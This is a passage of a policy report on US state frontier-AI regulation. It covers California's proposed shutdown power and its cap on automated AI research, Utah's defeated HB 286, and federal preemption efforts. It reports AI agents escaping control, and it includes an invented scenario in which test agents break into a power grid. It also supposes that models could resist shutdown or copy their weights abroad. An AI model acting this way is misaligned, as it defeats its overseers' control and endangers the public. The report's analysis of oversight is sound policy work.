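California's verifiers would work continuously and check the company against the state's standards, while Illinois's auditors will check each year whether a company kept its own promises. Wiblin says the verifiers would have full access to the people and information they needed, and the state would see their findings unredacted. In Illinois, a company can remove trade secrets and security details from the copy it sends to the state.

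The November plan would make the voluntary verification in SB 813 compulsory. The state would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning verifiers to companies rather than letting companies choose their own. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

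The plan would add a surcharge to verifiers' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access to AI. A 5 per cent surcharge on $20 million in fees would raise $1 million, which buys very little computing. It is also odd to tax safety evaluations when the plan aims to produce more of them, although companies could not avoid the tax by skipping one.

The plan would also require a company to prove that it was complying, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general must prove that the company broke a rule. If the company failed, Wiblin says, a court could require proof of compliance before any further model development. For example, suppose a standard required a company to keep records of what its agents do, and it had records for only 70 per cent of them. The missing records would count against the company, so the attorney general would not have to find out what the other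 30 per cent did.

This works well for duties that leave evidence, such as keeping records or running a test. It would work badly for a standard that a model must never deceive its developer, because no company could prove that. A careless standard could therefore let a court stop development at any company it covered. Wiblin argues that the plan is not radical, because the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller concession than agreeing to stop work until they are satisfied.

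### Incident reports within 48 hours

The deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, taking California's standard deadline from the longest of the three states to the shortest. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic article in a Dubai newspaper, reports that the deadline would be 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk.

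Developers would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. That rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear whether they would have to report a theft of model weights that had not yet led to an injury.

The wider rule could produce many reports. If Cal OES spent one working day on each of the 80 losses of control in Bonta's complaint, all from a single company, one analyst would need about four months. Legislators could let developers report minor cases briefly and in batches, but they should still require those reports, because a series of minor escapes may be the only warning before a serious one.

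The plan would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. People sometimes speak out only after they leave. In September, for example, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could "kill all humans".

### How a state shutdown order would work

The developer would have the first responsibility for containing a dangerous model. Each large developer would have to prepare a shutdown plan with its cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access to the model. An independent evaluator would check the plan for ways it could fail. For example, the model might resist shutdown or copy its weights to another server. An outsider might also gain access to the shutdown controls and commit blackmail by threatening to turn off a service used by millions of people.

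According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, the state could step in when an AI system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. UA.News describes the test as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. Both UA.News and CalMatters report that "state officials" would hold this power, without naming an office. Cal OES is used to acting quickly in emergencies, while the Government Operations Agency would probably know more about the models.

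A shutdown order would take effect immediately. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a judge to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. Afterwards, Cal OES would investigate what went wrong and update its safety guidance. Even SB 1047 did not let officials order a shutdown without going to court.

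### An emergency from detection to court

California has never used such a power, so an invented case may make it clearer.

At 2 a.m. on a Monday, a developer's monitoring software detects that 300 agents in a test of a model's hacking ability have reached the internet and broken into an electricity company's control systems. Following its shutdown plan, the developer stops the test, cancels the agents' passwords and asks its cloud provider to cut their connections. By 4 a.m. it has stopped 240 agents, but the other 60 are now running through stolen customer accounts on the developer's public service, which uses the same model.

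The developer reports the incident to Cal OES at 6 a.m. Its licensed verifier examines the records and confirms that the 60 agents are trying to cut off the power, which gives the state evidence of an imminent danger. The developer could stop all the agents at once by switching off the model's access to software tools, but it refuses because thousands of businesses rely on that feature. It prefers to search for the stolen accounts one by one, which may take two days.

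At 9 a.m. the state orders the developer to suspend the tools. It lets the ordinary chatbot keep running, because a model that can only write replies cannot operate a power grid, and the state is not allowed to restrict more than it needs to. The developer obeys, and the last agents stop within minutes.

That afternoon, the developer asks a judge to suspend the order, arguing that the emergency is over. The state replies that the agents could start again if the tools came back before the developer closed the stolen accounts. On these facts, the judge would probably leave the order in place, perhaps with another hearing in a day or two. By Thursday morning, the developer has closed the accounts and the verifier has confirmed it. The state withdraws the order, and Cal OES begins its investigation.

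The developer had an obvious reason to resist. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about $178 million a day. If the tools brought in 40 per cent of that, a three-day suspension would cost:

3 × 0.4 × $178 million ≈ $214 million

If the penalty were SB 53's maximum of $1 million, even if it were charged every day, the company would save a great deal of money by ignoring the order. The new law would therefore need much larger penalties, or a quick way to have a judge hold the company in contempt. A false alarm could also cost a company $214 million, and legislators would have to decide whether the state should compensate it. If the state always had to pay, officials might hesitate too long in a real emergency.

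Circumstances favour the state in this example. The developer reported the problem honestly, the verifier understood it within hours, and the agents depended on a service that the developer could switch off. If the agents had copied the model's weights to computers abroad, the 9 a.m. order would have achieved very little. According to Al Bayan, the November report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

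### The cap on automated AI research

To address recursive self-improvement, the plan would have companies report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could then cap that share if it judged that the risk had become unacceptable.

Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) paraphrases one supporter as saying that the report includes a ban on recursive self-improvement. That overstates the report's position. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the website of a campaign that wants a cap now, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

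The cap would apply to a simple fraction:

share = computing used by AI to do AI research ÷ all of the company's computing

Under a 10 per cent cap, a company that used 1,000 units of computing in a quarter could use 100 of them for automated research, while a rival that used 4,000 could use 400. The cap would favour the largest companies and allow them more automated research as they bought more chips. Better methods would also weaken it, because automated researchers that became twice as efficient could do the same work with half the computing. The state would probably have to lower the cap regularly or add a fixed limit on the total computing used for automated research.

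The campaigners argue that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late to impose a cap. They may be right, but the state does not yet know how much computing any company uses for automated research. A cap set today could be so high that it changed nothing or so low that it stopped harmless work. Legislators could get usage figures to the state sooner by requiring the first report within weeks of the law taking effect. With quarterly reports, the state also might not learn of a surge in early January until April.

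### What counts as AI research

A company could avoid the cap by calling its research something else. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research in a way that prevents this, which will be difficult because experts disagree about what they are trying to limit. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, some observers see AI tools that speed up research as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see them as more mundane because humans still direct the work.

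At one extreme, an agent that designs an experiment, runs it and chooses the next one without a human is clearly doing AI research; at the other, an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a line of code is clearly still the one doing the research.

Experiments are harder to classify. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of computing. Its agents use two units to plan experiments and write the code, and the experiments they launch use 98. The agents' share is 0.2 per cent if the law counts only the computing that runs them, and 10 per cent if it also counts the experiments. The higher figure is the better measure because the experiments produce the knowledge that improves the next model. But if the law does not mention experiments, companies will report the lower figure.

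Human approval creates another loophole. A company could require an employee's approval for every experiment its agents propose and call the result human-led research. That description is fair if she reads each proposal carefully and rejects a third of them, but if she approves 400 in four hours, she spends an average of 36 seconds on each and the agents are in charge. The company's records would show human approval in both cases, but a verifier could check how long she took and how often she rejected proposals.

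The cap's treatment of safety research may cause the most argument. An agent that searches a model for dangerous flaws is doing AI research, yet supporters of the cap would want more of that work. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a national strategy that speeds up defensive uses of AI while managing the risks of automated research. But an exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A wiser approach would be to include safety research in the quarterly reports and give it a separate, higher limit.

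Even with a good definition, verifiers will need to check companies' claims. A data centre's records can show how many chips a job used, but not whether a human or an agent thought of it. IFP wants the federal government to help develop technology to verify such claims. Until that technology exists, the cap would depend heavily on how companies label their own work and how many of those labels a verifier has time to check.

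### Reactions from companies, campaigners and the next governor

Anthropic's response was friendly but noncommittal. Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer and one of the three scholars who led California's 2025 expert report, said the company was encouraged to see progress on issues such as independent evaluation. CalMatters does not quote him on the shutdown power or the cap. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to have taken a public position on the November 2026 proposals.

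Newsom's office collected praise from several safety groups. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the report "sharp and tightly focused". Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI said Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the proposals became law. That seems generous, since Newsom's successor has to carry them through.

Public criticism has come mostly from people who want the state to go further. AI Special Session objects to the delay in imposing a cap, and Wiblin says he would strengthen parts of the plan. The companies and trade groups that opposed SB 1047 could reuse their arguments about cost, the shortage of experts and duplicated federal work. Those arguments are stronger here because this plan would let the state stop a product that people are already using.

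Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has become more supportive since September, when CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent would commit to what Newsom had laid out. In November he called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

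As Wiblin points out, that list does not include the cap. The omission may mean little, since politicians often leave things out of short statements, and Becerra's campaign website promises guardrails against harms that could emerge when AI "accelerates dangerous capabilities". But if legislators must drop a proposal to pass the rest, the cap is the obvious choice, because it is the hardest to define and would directly limit how fast some of the state's most valuable companies could improve their products.

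### How soon any of this could become law

On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. Otherwise, he said, it would happen "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

The calendar makes his deadline unrealistic. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that bills from the previous session died on November 30. The new legislature meets for about two hours on December 7 to organise, then recesses until January 4, the day Becerra takes office. The state constitution generally bars committees from considering a bill in a regular session until the 31st day after its introduction. A bill introduced on December 7 would therefore have to wait until January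 7, unless three-quarters of the house's members agreed to hear it sooner.

Legislators can choose between three routes:

| Route | Votes needed | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Majority in each house | January 1, 2028 |
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds in each house | As soon as the governor signs it |
| Special session called by the governor | Majority in each house | The 91st day after the session ends |

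CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that laws passed in the special session would take effect immediately, while Wiblin says they would take effect after about three months. The state constitution supports Wiblin's account, except for laws passed as urgency bills. If a special session ended on February 26, 2027, a non-urgency law would take effect on May 28, about seven months before an ordinary bill would.

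Wiblin cares about those months because he thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as summer 2027. That forecast could easily be wrong by years, but another large escape in 2027 would still be reason enough to want the reporting and shutdown rules in force before 2028.

An urgency bill needs 54 of the 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of the 40 in the Senate. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could pass one without Republican votes, but a few doubtful Democrats could demand a weaker bill. SB 1047 received 48 votes in the Assembly, six fewer than an urgency bill needs.

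Legislators seem interested. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) covers an October hearing at which they questioned AI company executives. The Assembly speaker has called AI safety a top priority. Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but did not name them. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the "pacing" of AI development, which seems like the natural place for a cap on automated research. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Wiener has won a seat in Congress and plans to introduce AI safety legislation there.

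The legislature would also have to fund the new work. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is at least eight times the estimated running cost of California's planned registry of AI auditors. California's agencies might need less than the federal center, but they would have to write standards, license verifiers and have someone available at any hour to judge an emergency.

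Newsom plans to issue another executive order in the week of December 7 so that agencies can start preparing before the bills pass. Agencies could begin hiring and drafting standards, but an executive order cannot give the state the new shutdown power, and Becerra could withdraw the order when he takes office on January 4.

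## Utah's defeated bill and the federal effort to displace state laws

In January 2026, while New York was finishing its amendments to the RAISE Act, Utah Representative Doug Fiefia introduced a frontier AI bill, House Bill 286 (HB 286). Fiefia is a Republican and a former technology sales manager at Google. The White House urged him to drop the bill, and the Utah House never held a final vote on it. Utah was legally free to pass the bill, because Congress had not preempted state AI laws.

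### What the Utah bill required

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) has much the same definitions as SB 53, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a "public safety plan", its name for a frontier AI framework, and to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. If lives were in imminent danger, developers would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another safety agency. The maximum penalties matched those in New York and Illinois.

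HB 286 was stricter than SB 53 about near misses. It would have required large developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI might have disputed whether the attack on Hugging Face met the second condition, but the lack of injuries alone would not have exempted it from reporting.

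The bill also protected whistleblowers in any job, whereas SB 53 protects only employees who work on safety. Under the Utah bill, employees could report a danger through the company's internal channel or in writing to the state's AI office, and sue if the company retaliated. A court could award double back pay, so an engineer earning $200,000 a year who was out of work for two years might have received $800,000 plus interest. However, the bill does not seem to have protected an employee who went straight to the police.

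Fiefia also included child safety in the bill. A large developer would have needed a separate child protection plan if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) estimated the cost to the state at $208,000 a year, plus $54,800 to start. That might have paid for one or two specialists to read large developers' plans and incident reports.

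### A one-sentence memo

On January 27, a House committee recommended the bill by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). When the bill reached the House floor on February 5, Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" it, or put it on hold.

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, says that the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill and considers it "unfixable" and contrary to the president's AI agenda. The memo gives no legal argument. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks without proposing any changes that would make the bill acceptable.

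The dated record in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), from a site that tracks legislation, puts Snider's motion a week before the memo, although UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places it a few days after. The memo therefore cannot explain why the House first put the bill on hold, though the earlier conversations might. The memo may well explain why the House never took the bill up again.

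House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states writing laws to tell the federal government "what to do on national security" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). HB 286 placed no requirements on the federal government, and it excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Schultz may have meant that states should not make policy on bioweapons and cyberattacks at all, which is a more reasonable objection.

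On March 3 the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee, and three days later struck the enacting clause, the words that give a bill legal effect. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill died in the Senate, but neither PRIA's record nor Better Utah's shows any action there.

HB 286 might have failed anyway, since many bills clear a committee and go no further. But in the same session the House passed another of Fiefia's AI bills, on chatbots that imitate friends or romantic partners, and Schultz supported that one. The most obvious difference between the two is the White House's opposition to HB 286, which seems to have had the effect of a preemption law without a vote in Congress or a court ruling. Fiefia could have answered a legal objection or accepted an amendment, but he could do little once the White House had called the bill "unfixable".

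A group of bereaved parents asked the governor and legislative leaders to revive the bill, and Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026) describes digital billboards in Salt Lake City aimed at the president's AI adviser. Republican legislators also wrote a joint letter against the pressure on Utah and other states, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The bill still failed. In June Fiefia ran for the state Senate and beat the sitting Republican senator in the primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, though voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to the bill.

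Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in 2027. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Adding an audit requirement would make the new bill more demanding than the one the White House opposed.

### Federal measures and their legal force

Congress can preempt state law by statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so with a binding rule if Congress has given it the power. The president cannot do so just by announcing a policy. The main federal measures since 2025 differ a great deal on this point:

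| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Legal force over state law |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Senate removed it from a bill in July 2025 | None, because Congress never enacted it |
| Executive Order 14365 | Signed December 11, 2025 | None; it directs federal agencies |
| White House legislative framework | Sent to Congress in March 2026 | None; it is a recommendation |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Proposed in July 2026 | None by itself |
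| FRONTIER Act | Under revision in the House | Yes, if Congress enacts it |

The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. State legislators, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

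### Lawsuits and broadband money

Trump then issued an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules. A challenged law stays in force during the suit unless a judge blocks it. In the first test of this approach, Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

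The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to "non-deployment funds" from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) Program, which pays to extend internet access. These funds are the money left over after the cost of building networks. The condition does not cancel a state's law, but it could make the law expensive to keep. A state with $100 million of this money at stake would be risking about 480 times the yearly cost of HB 286 to Utah.

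Trump also asked agencies to consider giving other discretionary grants to a state with an offending law only if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant. Of these steps, this would come closest to suspending a state law, though only with the state's consent. The order limits all of the steps to what "applicable law" allows, which leaves open whether the funding conditions are lawful.

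Commentators noticed that the order seemed to spare child safety laws, and Mintz contrasts this with the White House's opposition to HB 286, which dealt partly with children. But the exception only tells the president's advisers not to recommend that Congress preempt such laws, and it would not have covered the public safety plans in HB 286. If the White House objected only to those plans, it could have told Fiefia so.

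The advisers' recommendation came out on March 20, 2026, as a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Only Congress could enact it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

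### The FTC's argument about deception

Trump's order also required the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state AI laws. The commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft, and the FTC (2026) gives Colorado's original AI Act as its example. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People expect an AI system to give accurate answers.
2. A company that secretly steers the system towards some other goal deceives them, which violates the FTC Act.
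3. A state law that makes the company do this forces it to break federal law.
4. Federal law prevails, so the state law is "impliedly preempted" as far as the two conflict.

The last step holds if the others do, because a state cannot order a company to break a federal statute. The third step is the weak one. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC's theory concerns undisclosed objectives. A company could therefore often obey both laws by telling customers how it had adjusted the system.

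The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced. EFF (2026) also argues that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs were accurate enough. Steptoe, another law firm, points out that the FTC framed the statement as guidance rather than a rule. A judge might find its reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it. The FTC had not finalised the statement by early September, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*, and it was still a proposal at the end of November.

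The argument would hardly affect the frontier laws even if a court accepted all of it. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish documents and report incidents, but not to alter a model's answers. A company may train its model to refuse questions about pathogens in order to follow its framework, but it chose that safeguard itself and disclosed it publicly.

### From a three-year freeze to a floor

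The most serious attempt at preemption has been the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not general laws or rules on how people use AI.

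Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal version, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could therefore have cost a company $30 million, a much stronger deterrent than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

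Most critics objected to the freeze rather than to the federal duties. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current minimum for state laws into "a federal ceiling". In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the technology industry would use the clause in court to attack other state laws. That fear seems reasonable. A state ban on chatbots discussing sex with children, for example, concerns use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and its lawyers could argue that the state was really regulating development.

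House Democrats who lead the party's commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Obernolte and Trahan then split it into separate bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23 with four colleagues. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

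Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and control over what they buy. On November 19, Trahan proposed to replace the provision with floor preemption.

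### Two state duties under each version

Section 9(b) as introduced covers the incident reports that SB 53 requires, though a court might read the word "new" as exempting laws already in force. "New" more likely means any duty beyond those in the federal bill, because the sponsors wanted to bring the three state laws under federal control. Under that reading, Cal OES would stop receiving mandatory reports from developers.

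A federal office would receive them instead, but PRIA (2026) summarises the bill as giving the federal government 180 days to set up a confidential way to report critical safety incidents. If preemption began on the day the bill became law, an incident in those six months might not be reported to either the state or the federal government.

Under a federal floor, the outcome would depend on which reporting rule protected the public more. Trahan's revision makes stolen weights and loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt. If the federal deadline were also 15 days, as Tech Times reports it was in the June draft, SB 53 would require reports no sooner and for fewer events. A better federal duty would then probably replace California's. If California adopted the 48-hour deadline and wider definition in its November proposals, its rule should remain in force.

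New York's version is harder to assess because it sets a shorter deadline than a 15-day federal rule but covers fewer events. A judge comparing the rules event by event could keep New York's 72-hour deadline for a death caused by an escaped agent and apply the federal rule to a theft of model weights, but a judge who had to choose one rule for all events would need to decide whether speed mattered more than coverage. Congress should specify which comparison applies, because otherwise companies will fight over it in court.

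The original clause would also end Illinois's audit requirement. If Congress passed the clause before January 1, 2028, no Illinois audit would ever take place. Developers would still face some outside checks, because the federal bill has its own system of independent verification organizations, but Illinois would have no say in them.

Illinois's audit requirement might fare better if federal law set a floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. The June draft required audits every six months, while Illinois requires them once a year. But Illinois makes each company publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. According to PRIA, the FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports sent to the federal government from freedom of information requests. If those reports stayed private, Illinois could fairly argue that its yearly public audit protects people better than confidential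 audits done twice as often.

The original clause also has an odd gap because it covers transparency rules, audits and incident reports but not state orders to shut down a dangerous model. California might have been able to create its proposed shutdown power while losing the reports it would need to decide when to use that power. Utah would have kept HB 286's child protection plans but lost its public safety plans. A floor would give both states more room, but it would not stop the White House from calling legislators about a bill it disliked.

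### The argument for one national rule

Opponents of state laws usually argue that companies cannot cope with a "patchwork" of 50 different sets of rules. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned against "falling behind China" because of such a patchwork. Trump's order says the burden falls especially on start-ups.

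At the December debate that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example of conflicting state laws. Some require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict the collection or storage of the personal information needed to do it. He said such conflicts hurt small businesses most and might lead some services to leave a state.

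The three frontier laws share most of their text, so they do not conflict in this way, and their heaviest duties do not apply to small companies. The patchwork could become a problem if states began to require different tests or safeguards. California's plan for state-written standards is the first proposal likely to cause that, so the industry's argument applies better to the next few years than to the laws now in force.

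CCIA's chief economist estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expected from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. The frontier laws' requirement to publish a safety framework seems unlikely to stop a bank or a hospital from buying a chatbot, so the estimate is poor evidence against those laws.

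A better argument is that catastrophes cross borders. A pathogen released in Nevada would spread to other states. The federal government also has intelligence agencies, classified research on weapons and control over exports, and no state has all three. Fiefia himself told the December panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud.

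This is a surprising position for the sponsor of HB 286, whose public safety plans dealt only with catastrophic risk. It makes more sense if he sees his bill as a stopgap, since he said that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. The argument shows that a good federal law would be better than a good Utah law, but not that Utah should wait until there is one.

### The argument for letting states act

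Congress's record is the best reason for states to go ahead with their own AI laws. Eleven bills from the June package cleared the House Science Committee in the summer, but Saxena found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The three speakers at the December debate disagreed about most things, but none expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

Fiefia also criticized the length of the proposed freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If Congress had imposed such a freeze in February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047, it would have lasted until February 2027. California, New York and Illinois could not have passed any of their frontier laws, and states would still have been barred from responding to the attack on Hugging Face with new rules for developers.

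Fiefia also called the states "laboratories of democracy", which can test different approaches and give Congress examples to follow. So far the three frontier laws are too similar to be much of an experiment. Congress could still learn from their differences, particularly Illinois's audits and New York's specialised office, and would learn more if it let the laws run for a few years. HB 286 would also have tested whether companies could report stolen weights without excessive paperwork.

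EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, then rely on ordinary preemption to resolve direct conflicts. Companies would gain a common standard, and states would have less reason to write their own. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said similarly of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

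A floor comes close to this, but it gives companies less certainty than they want because any state could still pass something stricter the following year. Schruers's test was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", and a floor does not guarantee one. That uncertainty seems acceptable while nobody knows which safeguards work, but it will seem less so if several states adopt demanding standards that contradict each other.

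### Voluntary federal measures and the new Congress

The federal government's own oversight of frontier models relies mostly on voluntary cooperation, including for the reviews of new models under Trump's June 2 order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models but cannot block their release. The June draft would have given the center $100 million a year for three years.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms resemble part of Illinois's law, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, whereas Illinois's attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that does not hire an auditor. Neither the June order nor the accord displaces any state law.

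November's elections made a broad freeze on state laws much less likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the start of December. Her new version would reportedly add a floor, along with disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

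Democrats still cannot pass such a bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the party has. Trump could also veto a law that let stricter state rules stand. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and probably about 30 Republican representatives. An override seems very unlikely, although some Republicans are interested, including Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who will help lead a new House caucus on AI safety.

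The elections may have a quicker effect in the states. Democrats flipped six governorships, took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Many candidates had campaigned on data centres and surveillance rather than catastrophic risk, so new frontier laws are not certain. But the new Democratic officials will have much less reason than Utah's Republican leaders did to abandon a bill because the White House calls it unfixable.

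## Constitutional and practical limits on state action

A federal judge can strike down a state AI law that violates the Constitution, even if Congress never preempts such laws. As of December 2026, no company or federal agency appears to have sued over the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. The best evidence of how such a case might go comes from xAI's challenges in the past year to Colorado's AI Act and a California law on training data.

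### Colorado's AI Act and a lawsuit without a ruling

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the AI Act was due to take effect. The act told companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out xAI's four constitutional claims:

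- The act would violate the First Amendment by forcing xAI to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, and to publish statements about bias.
- It would violate the dormant Commerce Clause by regulating work done entirely outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices.
- It left key terms, such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system", too vague for a company to know its duties.
- It would deny equal protection, because its definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity.

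The Justice Department moved to join the case on the equal protection claim. It also objected that the law would require companies to prevent unintentional "disparate impact", in which a neutral system produces worse results for people of one race or sex. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), the motion was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's December 2025 executive order.

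Colorado's act was easy to challenge because the state's own leaders disliked it. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that xAI quoted doubts about the act from six prominent Democrats, including Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to defend it.

No court decided who was right. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers, Broadband Breakfast reports. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) identifies it as SB 26-189 and notes that the court had already paused enforcement of the old act. Federal judges can decide only live disputes, and once Colorado replaced the duties xAI objected to, a judge had nothing left to block. xAI could challenge the new law, but would have to show that the new duties also harm the company.

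The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but the state had already begun to back away from the act. Legislators delayed it in August 2025, and Polis's working group published a proposed rewrite on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued.

Some of xAI's claims would be weak against the frontier laws, which do not regulate how a model answers and make no exception for diversity. The laws' numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue also make a vagueness claim harder, although a company could still argue that a phrase such as "materially contribute" is vague. The claims about out-of-state work and compelled disclosure are more serious.

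### Training done in another state

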